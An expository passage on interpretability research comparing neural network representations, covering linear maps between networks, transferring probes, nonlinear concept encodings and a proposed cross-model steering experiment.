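*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats the Platonic and linear hypotheses as separate claims. A linear map can match two networks exactly even when neither represents a concept linearly. Suppose one network places smiling faces at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and other faces at (0, 0), while a second places the same faces at (0, 6), (0, −6) and (0, 0). Rotating the first network's activations by 90° and doubling them gives the second network's exactly, but no linear probe can separate smiling faces from the others in either network. Rotation and scaling preserve the shape of any arrangement of points, including a curved one.

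A good map does let researchers carry a known linear readout from one network to another. If h_B = M · h_A and a probe w reads a concept from network B, then

w · h_B = w · (M · h_A) = (Mᵀ · w) · h_A

so the probe Mᵀ · w reads the same concept from network A. The classifiers of Tasker and colleagues rely on this. It works only if the map is accurate for the part of h_B that the probe uses, which a high average similarity doesn't guarantee. Carrying over a steering vector requires a separate test, because the best vector for reading a concept isn't generally the best one for changing it.

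Two networks can also have directions for the same concept without a linear map between them. If one network stores the strength of a smile as s along some direction and the other stores it as s³, a threshold on either number can identify broad smiles. But raising s from 1 to 2 adds 1 in the first network and 7 in the second, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1 in the first and 19 in the second.

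A stronger test of whether a language model and an image generator share directions would use captioned photographs. The experimenter could match directions between the models using half of the photo-caption pairs, check that matched directions respond to the same pairs in the other half, and then steer each model along its own direction. If a direction makes the language model write about smiling people, its match should make the generator draw them. The generator should take no text input, so that the match can't come from a text encoder.
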